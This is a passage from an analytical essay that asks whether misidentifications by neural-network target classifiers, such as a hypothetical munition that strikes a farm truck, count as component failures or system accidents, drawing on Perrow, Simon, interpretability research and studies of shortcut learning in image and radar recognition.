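Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks analysts look for causes too late in a system's life. Theories such as Perrow's concentrate on what happens once a military is using a system, whereas Ding looks at how the military bought the software. American weapons programmes have usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors write the software, and soldiers try it only near the end. If the soldiers find a dangerous flaw, it is often too late or too expensive to change the design.

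In his account, soldiers can end up with confusing controls because few people with combat experience advised the designers. Developers also miss hazards that come from how soldiers actually use the system, and known problems remain because the process leaves no practical way to fix them.

A Patriot failure from the 1991 Gulf War illustrates the last two. An Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the Patriot's software had grown as the computer ran without a restart, so the battery failed to intercept the missile. Specialists had already written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted anyone would leave the computer running for so long. Ding concludes that this was not a normal accident, although the system was complex and tightly coupled, because engineers understood the cause and had a fix.

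He makes the same case for the 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 by the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which killed 290 people. The crew reported that the airliner was descending like an attacking aircraft, though the ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that it was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued years earlier for a display showing whether an aircraft was gaining or losing height, but his employer, the contractor RCA, did not add one. Without it, the crew had to compare altitude readings in their heads during a four-minute confrontation.

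Ding applies this to the Patriot as well. Hawley recalls that engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Over Kuwait, the Patriot faced thousands of friendly aircraft. The contractor might have made the automatic mode easier to control if it had worked with the Patriot's operators from the start. Hawley and a colleague at the Army Research Laboratory traced the operators' apparent shortcomings to decisions that developers, testers and commanders had made years earlier.

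Ding's argument persuasively explains where many failures come from. It conflicts less with Perrow's theory than it first appears to, as Ding acknowledges when he writes that the software process can be the reason militaries end up with complex, tightly coupled systems. Procurement can introduce the flaws, but that doesn't explain how they combine, which is Perrow's question. Three of Ding's four cases are accidents, so they can show that poor procurement preceded disasters but not how often it preceded safe systems. His one successful case is the planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which programmers revised within hours in response to its users. He admits that this case covers a single mission.

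Ding's argument would lead an investigator of the farm truck strike to examine how the training pictures were chosen. Soldiers or local drivers who knew that farmers load and park trucks on ploughed land could have pointed out the gap in those pictures, if anyone had asked them in time. An investigator who began with the wrong label, or even with the order to launch the munition, would probably miss the meeting where someone chose the pictures.

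### What the classification leaves unexplained

One drawback of classifying the whole accident is that the classification doesn't explain why the network erred. Suppose two armies use the same munition, and its classifier labels a farm truck as a rocket launcher in both. In one army, the supervisor who should have checked the picture was asleep. In the other, the supervisor ordered a pause, but a recent software update caused the pause to be processed as permission to attack. The first strike is a component failure accident and the second is a system accident, although the classifier made the same mistake for the same reason. An investigator who compares only the accident types could miss that both armies need to replace the same training pictures.

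The Tempe investigation has the same gap. The NTSB's timeline shows when the label changed from vehicle to other to bicycle, but not what in the sensor data led the software to each label. Restoring the car's record of an object's past positions and turning on Volvo's emergency braking can make such a mistake less deadly, but neither enables the software to recognise a person pushing a bicycle.

Classifying only accidents also leaves out the errors that did no harm. Ding reports that pilots in Iraq feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often. Almost none of those lock-ons became accidents, but they were the best evidence of what was wrong.

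A defender can answer that accident theory was never meant to explain individual faults. Perrow's analysis of Three Mile Island did not depend on knowing why the relief valve stuck. But the engineers who maintained the plant did need to know, because corrosion and a faulty spring call for different repairs. A network's makers likewise need to know why it made an error so that they can choose the right fix.

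The view also loses most of its force when the wider system is small. The Patriot and Uber cases involved crews, procedures, identification equipment and backup software, so there was plenty to examine besides the misperception. In the original farm truck case, the munition dives within moments of the wrong label, with no supervisor or second sensor in between. The wrong label is then the only failure, and every designer had foreseen that it could lead to an explosion. The whole accident is almost automatically classified as a component failure accident, which in practice is the same answer as treating the network as a part that failed. Yet weapons like this are the ones for which people most want to know why the network was wrong.

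## Whether a trained network can be divided into parts

Engineers can most easily explain why a machine went wrong if they can take it apart. A mechanic with a car that won't start tests the battery, then the starter motor, then the fuel pump, and each test is informative on its own. The makers of the munition's classifier would like to do the same by finding and correcting the few features that raised the launcher score for a load of pipes.

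A network resembles an ordinary assembly with a fault if its makers can trace the wrong label to a few separate features, but it looks more like one of Perrow's complex systems if the cause is spread across thousands of elements that nobody can study separately.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Few systems divide into fully independent parts. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly, whose walls between rooms insulate well, and whose partitions between cubicles within a room insulate badly. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm after a few hours, although the rooms will still differ. After several days, the whole building will have one temperature.

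Simon concludes that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run it depends on them "in only an aggregate way". In a building, for example, once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout.

The rates of heat flow show how good the division is. Suppose the two cubicles in room A exchange 98 units of heat per degree of difference, the two in room B do the same, and one cubicle in A exchanges 2 units with one in B through the wall. The exchanges of room A's cubicles total 98 and 100 units, or 198 together, and 2 of these, about 1 percent, cross the wall. A researcher can calculate the same share for a neural network by treating each element as a cubicle and the size of each weight as a rate of flow.

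Simon's two conclusions concern time, but a classifier that makes a single pass through its layers has no short run or long run. Researchers therefore also test what groups of elements do. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes "lesion" experiments, which switch off one group at a time and measure how far accuracy falls and whether it falls mainly for certain classes. These effects are compared with those of switching off random groups. If the munition's classifier had a separate launcher module, switching it off would badly impair its recognition of launchers and affect little else.

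Simon expected most complex things in nature to be nearly decomposable, and he explained why with a story about two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus has to start again whenever the telephone interrupts him, while Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Simon argued that complex organisms likewise had time to evolve only if they developed from stable intermediate forms.

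This argument gives little reason to expect modules in a trained network. Training can adjust every weight at every step, and an interruption loses almost no progress because engineers save the weights during training. So only measurement can show whether a network divides into modules. Simon also thought that people might largely fail to understand a complex system that isn't divided this way, because they would have to keep track of too many interactions at once.

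### Cutting a network along its weakest connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used an algorithm that cuts a network into 12 groups so that as little weight as possible runs between them. For each group they calculated the share of its connections that cross its boundary, as in the example of the rooms, and added up the 12 shares:

n-cut = sum over the groups of (weight crossing the group's boundary / total weight attached to the group)

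Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the average share of weight that crosses a boundary. If every element had equally strong connections to all the others, 12 equal groups would give a share of 11/12, or about 92 percent.

A network can divide fairly well just because some of its weights happen to be large and others small. To allow for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer at random and measured again. They did this 100 times for each of six well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Three of the six, with the n-cuts converted to shares, were:

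| Network | Weight crossing boundaries after training | Average for its shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

All six networks divided better than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies, so training does produce some structure. The gain is small, about three percentage points for VGG-16 and half a point for ResNet-50. Inception-V3 divides best, probably because its designers gave it a modular layout, and its shuffled copies divide almost as well. Even in that network, about a quarter of the weight crosses boundaries, compared with 1 percent in the building. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, covered smaller networks with most of their weights removed and described them as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

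How well a network divides also depends on its task. In one experiment by Filan and colleagues, each picture showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. It could process the two halves separately until the final step. All five networks trained on this task divided better than all 50 of their shuffled copies. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, two of the five networks divided better than all their shuffled copies. In the networks that added digits, about 82 percent of the weight still crossed boundaries between parts.

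Engineers can push a network towards separate groups. Before training, Filan and colleagues assigned each element to one of ten groups at random, then strengthened the connections within groups and weakened those between them. In simple networks, where every element connects to the whole of the next layer, this lowered the crossing share from about 74 to 48 percent, measured after they had removed most of the weights. Accuracy on handwritten digits stayed at about 98 percent. The method barely worked on small convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, lowering the share only from about 87 to 85 percent. Convolutional networks are a common choice for recognising objects in photographs, so a munition would be more likely to carry one.

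Such figures describe a network's wiring, not what its groups of elements do. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) notes that modularity in graph theory, the mathematics of connected points, differs in important ways from what engineers mean by a modular system. According to *Neural Sculpting* (2023), a standard modularity score often fails to distinguish networks with quite different structures. Two groups of elements could share few connections and still decide every label jointly, or share many connections that rarely affect the label. The measurements are therefore only weak evidence for the complex-system view. They make it unlikely that an ordinary image network consists of a dozen nearly separate parts, but an engineer might still find parts of another kind.

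### A car detector made of wheels and windows

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for parts on a much smaller scale. They studied single elements and the weights between them in InceptionV1, which won an image-recognition contest in 2014. One element in a middle layer responds to cars. It receives input from elements that respond to windows in the upper part of the area it covers and from elements that respond to wheels in the lower part.

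They found similar assemblies for other things. One element responds to dogs' heads facing left or right, because it combines two paths through earlier layers, one for each direction. They also worked out how elements that respond to curves combine signals from simpler elements in the layer before. They then set the weights of a replacement by hand, using only their own explanation, and it behaved much like the original.

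These results are strong evidence that a network is an ordinary assembly of parts. Someone who can rebuild a part from its description understands that part. If every part of the munition's classifier could be understood this way, its makers could check whether the launcher detector has an input for the mount that raises the tubes. If it had no such input, they could predict before any drone flew that the detector would respond to irrigation pipes.

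In the next layer of InceptionV1, which is much less orderly, the car signal spreads from one element to several that mainly respond to dogs. Another element responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no hidden similarity among these. They call such elements polysemantic. If an element with five meanings feeds another with five, the connection between them stands for 25 possible combinations, too many to consider one at a time. Olah and colleagues see this as a major obstacle to their approach.

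### More features than elements

A network can represent more features than it has elements, which Olah and colleagues call superposition. Each feature then corresponds to a combination of several elements' outputs. If there are two elements, their outputs can be plotted as coordinates on a plane, where each feature is a direction. Two features at right angles don't interfere with each other. If the network has to fit five features, it can space them 72 degrees apart, but then they interfere.

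To read a feature's strength, a later element multiplies the two outputs by the coordinates of that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. In an invented example, the five features are a tree, launch tubes, a haystack, a fence and a pond, in that order around the circle. The readings would be:

| What the picture shows | Tree | Launch tubes | Haystack | Fence | Pond |
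|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tree | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| A tree and a haystack | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

If the picture shows only a tree, the strongest reading is correct, and the later element could remove the two faint false readings by subtracting 0.4 from every reading. If the picture shows a tree and a haystack, their directions partly cancel, and their sum points exactly in the "launch tubes" direction. Subtracting 0.4 then removes the two true readings and leaves the false one.

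This can persist through training if trees and haystacks rarely appear together in the training pictures, because a rare error hardly changes the average penalty. Similarly, Olah and colleagues note that later layers of InceptionV1 can recover the dog signal accurately as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. In real layers the interference is usually much weaker than in this example, because a layer with hundreds of elements can have an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

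Superposition prevents a network from being divided element by element. In the example, switching off the first element changes the readings of all five features. Dividing the network feature by feature may still be possible, because the five features have definite directions. An engineer who knew those directions could list every pair of features that would produce a false launcher reading.

Superposition also gives the complex-system view a hidden connection, which the simple sum of tubes, soil and overhead view lacked. The tree and haystack features are both accurate, and nobody decided that they should share elements with launch tubes. The connection stays hidden until both features occur together, like the one between cargo and engines on the *Dauntless Colocotronis*. Olah and colleagues found superposition in a working network but did not trace a wrong label to it.

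### A baseball next to a whale

A year earlier, some of the same researchers had used what they knew about shared features to cause an error on purpose. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million ImageNet pictures through InceptionV1 and recorded one layer's outputs at a random spot in each. They arranged these records on a map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid and averaged the records in each cell. For each cell, they generated an image that would produce about the same outputs and estimated which labels the cell favoured.

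Carter and colleagues compared the cells that favour "great white shark" with those that favour "grey whale", and found that one of the shark images looked like a baseball. The feature apparently responds both to the red stitching on a ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network changed its label to great white shark. When they enlarged the baseball, the label changed to baseball.

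Similarly, the network seemed to use its features for steam locomotives to recognise a scuba diver's air tank. Carter and colleagues tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 pictures of the relevant class. The patches produced the intended label for about two in five pictures, and for about one in two when the researchers chose the most effective size and corner for each patch. The researchers also tried patches of random noise, to check that the patches did more than cover part of the animal.

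This supports the view of the network as an assembly. People looked inside it, identified a feature with two meanings and used it to produce errors they had not observed before, much as a mechanic who sees a worn belt can predict that it will slip. But the predicted error was absent from at least half of the pictures. Carter and colleagues also picked the patches themselves, tested one network, and warned that not every comparison of two classes yields a patch that works.

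Their map also leaves out most of the ways features can combine. A few hundred elements mixed in different amounts give far more combinations than anyone could draw, so the map shows only those that occurred in the sampled pictures. Someone who holds the complex-system view would expect the worst errors among the combinations it omits.

### Sparse features in newer image models

Researchers have since tried to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained on the outputs of one layer. It converts them into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero for any given picture, and then rebuilds the original outputs from that list:

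layer's outputs ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each f is the strength of one feature and each d is that feature's direction. In the tree and haystack example, the layer has two outputs and the list would have five entries. Ideally, each entry would have one meaning, so the list would serve as a parts catalogue.

The method works fairly well on image models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied it to DINOv2, a general-purpose image model from Meta. People could interpret the features it found, and a classifier that used them performed competitively on pictures unlike those in its training set.

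People can easily misunderstand what a feature responds to. They usually name it after the parts of a picture where it is strongest, but many newer image models are transformers, which mix information from the whole picture at every layer. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced which parts of a picture cause a feature to respond, and found that these often differ from the parts where it is strongest. One feature seemed to stand for an open mouth, but it responded only if eyes and a nose were present too. To check their method, they inserted the parts it had identified into pictures, and this affected the features more than inserting the parts where the features were strongest.

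If a "tubes" feature in the munition's classifier responds only to tubes on soil, the engineers have separated tubes from soil in name only, and the interaction they wanted to study is inside that one feature.

A feature may also have the right direction and still not affect the output as its name suggests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used a small artificial model whose true features the researchers knew. One type of sparse autoencoder found directions that all matched true features, but the paper treats this as only a correlation, because the autoencoder might not activate a feature when the thing it stands for is present. In the paper's stricter test, researchers present an input in which only one feature is active, set that feature to zero and check whether only the matching output drops. They then force the feature on in an input that lacks it and check whether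 the output rises.

Two lists of parts for the same layer can also disagree. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compared autoencoders trained on DINOv2 from different random starting points. For one matched pair of features, it tested whether removing one could stand in for removing the other. The mismatch between the two effects was 0.17 to 0.18 within the layer, below the limit of 0.25, but 0.42 to 0.45 at the model's output, and it stayed well above the limit there on three separate sets of pictures. The two features therefore looked interchangeable within the layer but affected the output differently. The study singles out this pair as a persistent wrong prediction, so the case shows that such mismatches happen but not how common they are.

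*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to a model that classifies pictures of aircraft, a task close to military target recognition. It notes that the pictures that activate a feature most strongly may look alike to people, but this doesn't show that the feature influences the model's output, so researchers should also test features by intervening on them. The results of an intervention can also be hard to interpret. If the evidence for a label were spread over many features, suppressing any one of them might not change the output, even if that feature contributed to it.

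### Repairing one kind of mistake

Other studies have corrected unwanted behaviour with small changes to a network. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) traced sets of connections in vision transformers that are responsible for recognising a particular class, and others behind typographic attacks on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. In such an attack, a word written in the picture misleads the model about what the picture shows. Switching off a set of connections could correct unwanted behaviour. For example, removing connections related to violent content could change how CLIP interpreted an image.

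*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a procedure that would suit the farm truck case. The munition's makers would sort their training pictures into those with bare soil and those without. For each layer in turn, they would find the sparse features that are clearly more active, on average, in the pictures with bare soil, set them all to zero and measure accuracy again. One version of the procedure allows a loss of up to 4 percent in accuracy on other groups of pictures in order to improve accuracy on the group that the model handles worst. This suggests that features tied to a misleading background may also help the model classify other pictures.

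*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) describes an even smaller repair. The researchers tested it on standard collections with a known misleading correlation. In Waterbirds, for instance, most water birds appear in front of water. Studies using such collections usually report accuracy on the worst group, such as land birds photographed in front of water. The edit gave the best worst-group accuracy of all the methods compared on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, another such collection. With the best setting on MetaShift, accuracy on the worst group was only 0.1 percentage points below the average. A stronger edit made a different group the worst, because that group depended more on the feature being removed. Lowering the bare-ground weight in the simple launcher score had a similar drawback.

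These repairs are the best evidence that engineers can treat some errors as ordinary faults, but they don't show that the errors had simple causes. Changing a weight close to a network's output can cancel an error that arose in thousands of places earlier in the network. The procedure for CLIP also requires engineers to know the misleading correlation in advance, and the munition's makers learned of theirs from the strike.

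Repairs of this kind matter less to the other two views. If engineers find the features responsible, someone who thinks nothing failed can describe the functional insufficiency more precisely, as "relies on bare soil" instead of a list of every scene that goes wrong. But the discovery wouldn't settle whether the reliance was a fault. An analyst who classifies the whole accident would put the strike in the same category as before.

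### How much remains unexplained

None of these studies measures how much of an image model's behaviour its known features account for. The partial evidence suggests that much is still unexplained. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual elements and wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model". They could not explain the role of many of the smaller weights even for the curve detectors, which they understood best.

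They also admit that statements about a small group of elements cover much less than statements about a whole model, but they hope that, with enough effort, researchers can break the larger statements down into the smaller ones. That would require something like Simon's near-decomposability, because the separate explanations have to add up to an explanation of the whole. The car detector suggests that they sometimes do. One layer later they may not, because elements that detect dogs also carry the car signal.

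To investigate the farm truck error with current methods, the makers could run the farmer's picture through the network again, set the features they think stand for bare soil to zero, and check the label. If it changed to "truck", they would have good evidence that those features contributed to the error, though others might have too. If it stayed "rocket launcher", they couldn't easily tell whether the evidence for a launcher was spread over many features or they had misunderstood which features respond to soil.

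## Whether errors learned from training data can be anticipated

The makers of the munition's classifier might have anticipated a wrong label even if they could not find which features caused it. This matters for Perrow's test because a system accident is one in which failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. Foresight can be more or less detailed. The makers knew that the network would make some mistakes, because they had measured its error rate. They could also have known that it might confuse a vehicle with its surroundings, because radar specialists had warned of this by 2005. But they did not know that it would mislabel a truck with irrigation pipes on a dry, ploughed field.

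### How a shortcut survives testing

A network can learn a shortcut when something other than the object goes along with the label in its training pictures. Suppose 950 of 1,000 pictures of launchers show them on bare soil, and 950 of 1,000 pictures of civilian trucks show them on roads. A rule based only on the ground would label 95 percent of the pictures correctly. Training strengthens whatever lowers the penalty for errors, so the network comes to rely on the ground as well as the vehicle. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes this process in radar recognition, where networks can fit the background to reduce their training errors.

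Before training, the makers set aside a random fifth of the pictures for testing. These have about the same proportions as the rest, so the ground rule scores about 95 percent on them too, and the makers conclude that the network recognises launchers. Then the army uses the munition at harvest time, when perhaps 60 percent of the trucks below are on fields, and the ground rule mislabels those trucks. The network has not changed since the test, but the correlation it learned no longer holds.

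### Coyotes and chest X-rays

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona measured how much worse a network identifies animals in places it was not trained on. They used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The background at each camera hardly changes, so a network can learn it along with the animals. They trained a network on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from other days at the same places and from nine new places. It mislabelled 19 percent of the animals at the familiar places and 41 percent at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar.

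When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to the animal, the error rate fell to 8 percent at familiar places and 20 percent at new ones. Much of the error therefore came from outside the animal, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new places. Lighting also varies between places, and cropping doesn't remove that variation. Researchers still use this collection to test how well models handle unfamiliar regions, as in *WildIng* (2026).

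Networks can also learn correlations that people would never notice in an image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34 percent of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and in Indiana. A network could identify the hospital system for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and the hospital system alone is enough to make a good guess about whether a patient has pneumonia.

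Zech and colleagues scored their pneumonia detectors by the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH combined. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the same combination, but only 0.805 among Mount Sinai's patients, 0.733 among the NIH's and 0.815 among patients in Indiana.

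They then created the shortcut on purpose by choosing patients so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. This improved the network's results on new patients from the same two hospitals but not in Indiana. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those two hospitals. An engineer who knew only the disease rates and that a network can recognise the hospital could have predicted these results.

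Researchers who know about such shortcuts can still miss them. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt to remove them from X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and patients with pneumonia. The researchers eliminated large age differences between the groups, marks left by image processing, and differences in lung position. The networks still learned to recognise where the X-rays came from, and the researchers could only suggest how, for example from the signature of an X-ray machine in a COVID-19 ward.

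Another team expected fewer shortcuts in X-rays from a single region. Their paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reports that networks trained on such a collection also did well on X-rays from that collection but poorly on those from others.

### Equal scores from different networks

A test score doesn't reveal which correlation a network relies on. Suppose that in all of the makers' pictures, launch tubes and bare soil appear either together or not at all, and that the software labels a vehicle a launcher if this score is above 0.5:

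launcher score = a × tubes + b × bare soil

On these pictures only the sum of a and b matters, so a network with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 gets the same results as one with a = 0.3 and b = 0.7. Outside the collection they make opposite mistakes. The network that relies on tubes would mistake a load of pipes on a road for a launcher (0.9) and label a load of hay on a field harmless (0.1). The network that relies on soil would label the pipes harmless (0.3) and mistake the hay for a launcher (0.7).

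In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in details such as the random starting weights. The networks scored about the same on ordinary tests but behaved differently under stress, for example on degraded photographs, a problem they call underspecification. Developers who train two networks the same way may therefore get different errors, and they can't use an ordinary test to find out which errors each network has.

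### Recognising vehicles from the ground around them

Recognizing vehicles in radar images is close to the munition's task. Researchers have tested it for more than 25 years on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, and networks now label about 99 percent of its test images correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the strip of ground that remained. The network identified the missing vehicle 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

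The ground contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but a network that also sees the vehicle might ignore the ground. Shaya cites more direct evidence from Belloni and colleagues, who took a network trained on whole images and tested it on images with the ground removed. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent, though the unfamiliar blank areas may have caused part of the drop.

Shaya also compared two networks that both scored 99.1 percent on whole MSTAR images. When trained on the ground alone, one scored 73 percent and the other 79. The second was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, which one might expect to make it better at recognising vehicles. The usual score on whole images does not show this difference.

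A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, contains images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in several landscapes. Shaya trained networks on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested them on images from around factories, in a city and in woodland. Random guessing would identify the vehicle type correctly 2.5 percent of the time.

| What the network saw in training and testing | Accuracy in familiar landscapes | Accuracy in new landscapes |
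|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and ground | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In new landscapes the network did better without the ground, so the background was misleading it, but removing the ground recovered only 8 of the 74 points the network lost. The "vehicle only" images still included some soil, because the visible square was wider than most vehicles. Even so, the background seems to explain only a small part of the failure, and an engineer who checked for that shortcut would still have been surprised by the rest.

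Accuracy also fell when the radar's angle changed. With a fixed amount of training data, it averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45.

Shaya then replaced half of the training images for 30 of the 40 vehicle types with images from the test angle. The images for the other ten types stayed the same, but with a 45-degree gap, accuracy on those ten fell from 22 to 9 percent, and the network labeled about nine in ten of their images as one of the 30 types. It seems to have learned to label any vehicle seen from the test angle as one of the types it had seen from that angle. Perrow warned that safety devices can create new interactions, and here better data for most vehicles created a shortcut that harmed the rest. These results come from a preprint by one author, who used few network designs, so other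 researchers still need to repeat them.

### The Air Force's target recogniser

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a similar failure. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the Air Force first gave an experimental program data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The program then received data from another sensor, which was used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90 percent. At those rates, a supervisor who relied on the program's confidence would expect about 10 of every 100 labels to be wrong, when about 75 would be wrong.

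The story is credible but rests on one officer's remarks. Defense One does not report how many images were used or how the Air Force measured accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account does not show which change reduced accuracy. Shaya's average of 26 percent at a 45-degree gap shows that a change of angle alone can reduce accuracy this much, at least in radar images.

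Later accounts have made the test sound more like combat. A 2026 article in Air Force Times reports that the 25 percent accuracy occurred "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a test of an experimental program. The Air Force Times article also gives figures for the Maven targeting platform, from Pentagon data published in 2024. Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy falls below 30 percent. The Pentagon therefore knows at least one kind of condition that makes Maven's errors more likely.

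### The tank detector that probably never existed

People have often illustrated shortcuts with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a network to find tanks hidden among trees, and it passes every test but fails when the Army tries it on new photographs. Someone then notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

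*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects some twenty versions of the story, which differ in their details. In some the tanks are American and in others Soviet, or plywood. Instead of tanks, the network may have learned to recognize clouds, the time of day or the way a laboratory developed the film. The writers cite one another or nobody, and none names the laboratory. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus left the word out when he told it in a book that year. *Detecting Tanks* also looks for the origin and considers a well-known set of test images, but the 1992 article rules it out as the source.

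The tank story may have grown out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled raising in about 1963, at a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks in pictures. He pointed out that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might have learned only to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't claim that anyone had confirmed that the network worked this way.

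At about the same time, Laveen Kanal and others at Philco-Ford were working on recognising tanks in aerial photographs for the Army. The Army classified their final reports, which may have kept them from correcting any rumour. According to the essay, an earlier report from the project described image processing that removed differences in overall brightness. If this was the work Fredkin heard about, it probably did not have the flaw. The essay's suggestion that he heard about this work is conjecture, but it fits the evidence better than any version of the legend.

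According to the essay, shortcuts are a real problem, but the story exaggerates it. Engineers now vary the brightness of training pictures at random and usually start with a network that has already learned from a million or more varied photographs. A shortcut is less likely to work across so many pictures.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in models that answer questions about pictures and were trained on much larger and more varied collections. They started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept the 124 in which a misleading feature seemed to be responsible. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to say that it is raining when the sun is shining. For each of the 124 questions, they generated ten new pictures that contained the misleading feature. OpenAI's o3 answered 50 percent of the questions about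 these pictures correctly and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37 percent, compared with 85 and 79 percent on ordinary questions. Guessing would give about 41 percent.

Yang and colleagues' selection exaggerates the problem, because they kept only questions on which the feature made at least one of three models do much worse. But the same features also misled o3 and Claude, which were not among the three. Only about 1 percent of GPT-4o's mistakes passed all the checks, which supports the essay's more relaxed view, although strict checks may have excluded many real shortcuts. Companies have since replaced these models, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that models of this type may rely on the background even when the object is missing.

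### Expecting a kind of error without knowing the case

If anticipating an error requires only knowing its kind, the farm truck strike was anticipated. Fredkin suspected a shortcut after seeing only two pictures, and the munition's makers had thousands. Shaya estimates that checking whether a network relies on the background takes two extra training runs.

But that standard is so loose that no accident would count as a system accident. Reactor designers have known at least since 1984, when Perrow published *Normal Accidents*, that small failures sometimes combine in unexpected ways. If that general knowledge counted as anticipation, no nuclear plant accident since then could be a system accident.

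Requiring the makers to foresee the exact scene would be too strict, because then almost no accident, not even the Fermi meltdown, would count as a component failure accident.

A more useful standard is whether the expectation was specific enough to act on. Makers who notice that nearly all their launchers were photographed on bare soil know to photograph trucks on soil too. A general suspicion that the network may rely on something unnoticed doesn't help them choose what to photograph, though it may be a good reason to restrict where the army uses the munition. This standard also fits Three Mile Island, where a written warning had changed nothing at the plant.

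The number of possible combinations limits how specifically the makers can predict errors. If they list 20 features that might matter, such as bare soil, shadows, tubes and an overhead view, there are 1,140 ways to choose three of them, and a determined company could photograph every combination. With 1,000 features, there are about 166 million. The COVID-19 researchers had a harder problem, because the features that misled their networks were not on their list.

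Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had the same problem even though he knew the tank story. His project photographed 54 kinds of insect in vials of alcohol, one kind at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the network learned to recognise the bubbles. He discovered this only when he mapped which parts of the pictures influenced the labels. Afterwards he advised others to randomise the order "even if you don't know what you are controlling for".

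Dietterich's advice shows that engineers can sometimes plan for a shortcut they can't identify. Yang and colleagues tried to do this by telling GPT-4o that a picture might contain misleading features, without saying which, and asking it to describe them before answering. Its accuracy on the original 124 questions rose from 16 to 42 percent, still about what guessing would give. Training another model on some of the shortcuts raised its accuracy on different ones from 35 to 78 percent, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about 14 points.

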